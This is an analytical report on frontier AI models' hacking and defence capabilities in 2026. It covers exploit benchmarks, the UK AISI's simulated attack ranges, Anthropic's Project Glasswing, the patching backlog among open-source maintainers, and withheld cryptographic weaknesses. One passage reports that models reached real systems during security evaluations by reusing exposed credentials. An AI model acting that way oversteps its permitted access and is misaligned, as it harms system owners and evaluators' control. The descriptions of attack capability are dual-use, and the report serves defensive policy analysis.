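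Attack and defence skills are likely to grow together, because a model that could not attack would probably be a worse defender. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic's tools for checking patches try to trigger the original bug again, then run the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. Testing a company's network for weaknesses, one of the skills the Sonnet 4.5 team chose to improve, involves much the same work as breaking into it.

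But the skills do not all improve at the same rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evasion, or hiding from security tools, rose only from 51% to 52%. Most defenders have less use for evasion than for finding flaws, so it may be one of the few skills that a developer could neglect without much harm to defenders. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and the scores do not show whether OpenAI held the skill back on purpose.

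A developer that cannot separate a model's offensive skills from its defensive ones can still try to tell attackers from defenders, although this cannot work for open-weight models. Anthropic has introduced a Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to let it block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

### Harder exploit tests

By April 2026, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of the older tests. Some of its success on past flaws may have come from memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

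Academic researchers soon built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable version and the patch, much like an attacker working from a published fix. Automatic checks then measure its progress through 16 steps, ending with full control of the V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a tab.

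ExploitGym is broader, with 898 past flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. For each flaw, the model has two hours to run its own code where it should not be able to. The table compares the two Claude models on both tests and on the Firefox experiment.

| Test | Protections | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, several hundred attempts | Browser sandbox absent | 2 | 181 |
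| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | V8 sandbox on | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Optional protections off | 15 | 157 |

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's makers verified the results. The ExploitGym total also understates the models' ability, because some of the flaws probably cannot give an attacker control. The test's makers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of them could. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all the flaws in the test.

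Cheng and colleagues also ran an Anthropic test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They chose 12 real thefts that came to light after the models' training data ended, so the models were less likely to succeed from memory. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally capable. Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

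Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after the model appeared, but so did spending on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Public tests of finding flaws in source code couldn't settle the question because they had all become too easy. Epoch AI thought the model had probably improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging severity, both of which save human reviewers' time. The clearest advance in April was in writing exploits, which is slightly awkward for Anthropic's position because attackers need exploits more than defenders do.

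Mythos Preview's lead in these tests did not last long either. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to offer to ordinary paying customers, had scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The model may have memorized some of the older flaws, which could explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the new flaws may also be harder. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but judging by these scores it took about four.

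### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the most thorough outside tests of whole attacks. It builds the simulated networks for these tests with expert help and gives the model access to the network at the start.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

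Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI's tests also offer a check on Clinton's estimate that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by 7 to 10 months. The Decoder reported in August that the gap was about 7 months on the ranges and smaller on narrower tasks. AISI gave the range figure less weight because it came from fewer scenarios.

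AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts without a password for the company's network and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

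GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking skills. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

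Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. An important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. Twelve successes on one network are good evidence that the models can reliably break into that network, but weaker evidence of how they would do against other companies, most of which use cloud services that the range did not include. Irregular had found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, so results depend heavily on what a tester means by "hardened".

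Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but nobody was watching the alerts. A range like this cannot show whether a security team would have noticed the intruder, how quickly it would have acted, or whether the model could have got back in afterwards. Fifteen hours would give an attentive team a fair chance to respond, and the flat evasion scores suggest there might have been something to notice. This is less reassuring for a small company with nobody on duty at night.

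The tests used OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other developers' models later. The results are still relevant to Anthropic's argument, which is about AI in general. A company with access to the model could use the same skill to attack its own network first, and at $168 a run it could afford to do so often. It would then need to be able to fix what it found.

Tests also carry risks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Anthropic and other developers had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

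### Tests that measure defence

Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only explicitly defensive test in Epoch AI's collection. The model reads reports about attackers' methods, writes rules to detect those methods in records from computers and cloud services, and is scored on how well the rules work. This is closer to a security team's daily work than any of the exploit tests, and it covers attacks such as password theft that patching cannot stop. But a detection rule is only one part of a defence, because someone still has to investigate the alert and remove the intruder.

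The US defence research agency DARPA publicly tested automated patching in its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. Teams, some of which used Claude, built systems that searched millions of lines of code for flaws to patch. The organisers had planted some of the flaws, but the systems also found real ones that nobody had known about, and patched some of those.

Anthropic has improved its methods since it compared Sonnet 4.5's patches with human ones. It now checks that the flaw is gone and the program still works, so any valid repair counts, though it says it cannot guarantee that a patch that passes is ready to use. Anthropic described this method in March 2026 but gave no success rate, so there is no direct update to the 15% from 2025.

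Attack is easier to test than defence, because a captured password or a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded. A defender's score should also count false alarms, broken services and the time people spend checking the model's work. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, equal laboratory scores for attack and defence would overstate how well defenders are doing. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology ministry and the NCSC, acknowledges that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real-world performance, and describes work to try frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

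## What happened when defenders used the models

Anthropic's early evidence that Claude helped defenders included customer testimonials. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it quoted HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. HackerOne said the model cut the average time its AI agents took to process a report by 44%.

Testimonials are weak evidence, because Anthropic chose whom to quote and HackerOne sells a service that uses the model. Intake is also only the first step in fixing a flaw. If intake took one day and the repair took another 30, cutting intake time by 44% would shorten the whole process by less than 2%. Removing flaws from the software people use matters more than faster intake, and Project Glasswing is Anthropic's largest attempt to do that.

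### Who got access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

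Anthropic gave defenders access first because it thought other companies might soon release similar models without safeguards, and because it did not consider its own safeguards good enough for a general release. Starting with companies such as Apple and Microsoft also made sense because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update.

Anthropic says the programme began with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new partners are based in more than 15 countries, with many in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

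A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use that blocks dual-use hacking work. The US government then suspended access to Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5, under export controls. Access had resumed by August, but the suspension showed that defenders who rely on one company's model can lose it for reasons outside their control.

In August Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities available to more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that users who can instruct the model directly pose the greatest risk. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore let Mythos 5 run the scans in Claude Security and began working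 with security companies to build the model into their tools.

The Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for vetted security professionals, had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

### What the partners found

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, an average of roughly 200 each. For comparison, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, puts reports of AI-discovered vulnerabilities in single or double digits through most of 2025.

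Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, used the model to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and fixed them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148.

The Firefox result is the most useful of these because Mozilla both found and fixed the flaws. However, Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the result is not a clean comparison of the two models. The total of ten thousand is harder to assess because outsiders cannot check it and Anthropic did not report how many of those flaws the partners had repaired.

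Mythos Preview helped one partner, a bank, stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Better code would not have prevented this crime. It is a single case, but it is relevant to the stolen passwords and deception that appear throughout Anthropic's threat reports.

### From suspected flaws to patches

Anthropic published much more detail about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

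Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, so the usual 90 days had not run out. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count probably missed some patches. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also already overloaded, and several told Anthropic so. Some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

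Later figures allow a test of the first of these reasons. They cover flaws of every severity, so the right baseline is the matching totals for May, not the 75 out of 530. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on the dashboard itself.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
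|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. The 90-day window explains only part of this. By November, more than five months had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports would raise that figure somewhat, and some of the flaws are too minor to be urgent.

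In the simple model of zero-days described earlier, better search tools keep increasing exposure if defenders fix half or less of what they find. As of November, open-source projects had fixed only 12%. That share will rise as more patches arrive, but the projects would have to patch much faster for Anthropic's long-run forecast to come true in this model.

The outside review process is a bottleneck, as are the maintainers. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers through this process. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without the same independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.

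Companies fixing their own code move much faster than open-source projects. In the first three weeks after Claude Security launched, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to accept the change. It did not say how serious the patched flaws were or how many others the same companies left open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has likewise fixed far more problems in its own systems than open-source projects have fixed from its reports.

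### The dispute over the data

Bruce Schneier, whose long-term view is close to Anthropic's, sharply criticised the May results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), posted on 8 June, he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". He objected to Anthropic withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no evidence for this in the post.

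Anthropic had already explained in May that it was holding back details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It promised to release more once users had installed the fixes. By November the dashboard listed public records for flaws in well-known programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice, and cryptographic fingerprints for thousands of others. That partly answers Schneier on the open-source work, but the partners' ten thousand flaws are as hard to check as they were in June.

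Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has done the most thorough outside audit. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws against nearly 38,000 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure. But 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard total is 629. Garrity had spotted a mismatch in September, when, according to VulnCheck, the dashboard total was 421. That total has since risen by about 200, not by the 15 that Garrity counts from the ledger. Comparing either number with all 38,000 findings is also harsh on the maintainers, who had been told about only 5,087 of them.

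Garrity also noticed that the number of findings marked as duplicates jumped from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the jump shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs twice. In September, Garrity found that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of rediscovery.

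The most damaging criticism concerns accuracy. On the dashboard, 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. Yet of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that a project does not intend to fix. Curl is one project and may be unusual. Even so, its maintainers had to read all those reports, and a high score on Anthropic's measure does not mean that maintainers will find most reports worth reading.

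### Patching faster

In May Anthropic repeated its April advice to release and install patches faster. It also recommended precautions that help even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

Anthropic has since announced, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), that it will give developers 30 days to fix high and critical flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027, and that Anthropic's reason is that AI makes it more likely someone else will find the same flaw.

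If attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months mostly helps them. But the new deadlines will be hard on the maintainers who asked for more time. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, well under 30 days. That average presumably excludes bugs that hadn't been patched yet, which were the large majority in May. Unless maintainers get more help, the shorter deadline could lead to more flaws becoming public before a fix exists.

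### The Cyber Mission

Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission on 8 October in response to Glasswing's limited effect on risk. The new programme puts more of its effort into helping people make repairs.

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners, including the industrial security company Dragos and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Sabin also notes that it was unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's operations, and that Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing.

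The first gap is more serious. An office can restart a computer to install a patch, but a water plant may not be able to stop a pump. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". On-site engineers are a sensible response, but they are scarcer than access to the models.

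Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects' code and sends maintainers its findings, with suggested fixes, before anyone has checked them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. The scanner removes that delay by leaving maintainers to check the findings themselves, as curl's team ended up doing.

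Projects receive these reports only if they opt in. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) also states that the service is for projects that already keep up with serious, verified reports. The projects struggling most to keep up are therefore the least suited to it. They may get more from a fund Anthropic announced in August, which provides $35 million in Claude credits for patching and automating repairs, though volunteers cannot use the credits to cover living expenses while they review patches.

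### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. Everyone else had to use weaker or more restricted models, although they benefited whenever a member fixed software they used.

Restricting access also gives Anthropic a good deal of power over its customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Fortune wrote in April 2026 that one company was effectively deciding who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do this kind of work.

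The October tiers widen access, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits them to paying customers who apply and qualify. A small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply. Its best hope is probably the August approach, in which a security product it already uses runs the model in the background.

The head start was short. In August, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported on a letter in which AI companies and others urged organisations to use the "defenders' window" while it lasted. The next month, about five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for ordinary paying customers. At that point, Anthropic knew of only 421 patches to open-source software that had resulted from its reports.

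### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One is against HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other is against a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could explain both openly.

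It handled the next discoveries very differently. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies backed the call the same day in the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They did not mention any new weakness.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave the reason in a second text, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect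 the US post-quantum standards. Both companies moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

This is coordinated disclosure on a far larger scale. The repair is also harder, because no one can patch a flaw in the mathematics and every organisation that uses the affected methods has to replace them. Withholding the details gives organisations time to do that, but they have to act on a warning they cannot check themselves. The government's own announcement makes the warning more credible than it would be on a company's word alone.

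Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, reported the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Even a fast migration to new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, however quickly defenders adopt AI.

### What has happened to real attacks

*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an independent analysis for Epoch AI, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI contributed heavily to the increase, though organisations were also spending more on looking for vulnerabilities. The count covers disclosures rather than attacks, and it would be expected to rise if defenders were clearing a backlog.

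There is less evidence on exploitation. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used two of them, including a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if developers had succeeded in fixing the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also covers only flaws that Anthropic's work brought to light, so it would miss attackers who used AI to find different ones.

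Annual breach statistics do not settle the matter either. Anthropic supplied some of the findings about attackers' use of AI in Verizon's 2026 data breach report, a standard industry reference, from accounts it had banned. Those findings cannot independently confirm Anthropic's case reports.

A shorter gap between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it would fit Anthropic's warning about rapid exploits, but would not prove that AI was responsible. An exploit written by a skilled person can look much like one written by a model, and investigators seldom have the attacker's prompts or tools, which they would need to tell the two apart.
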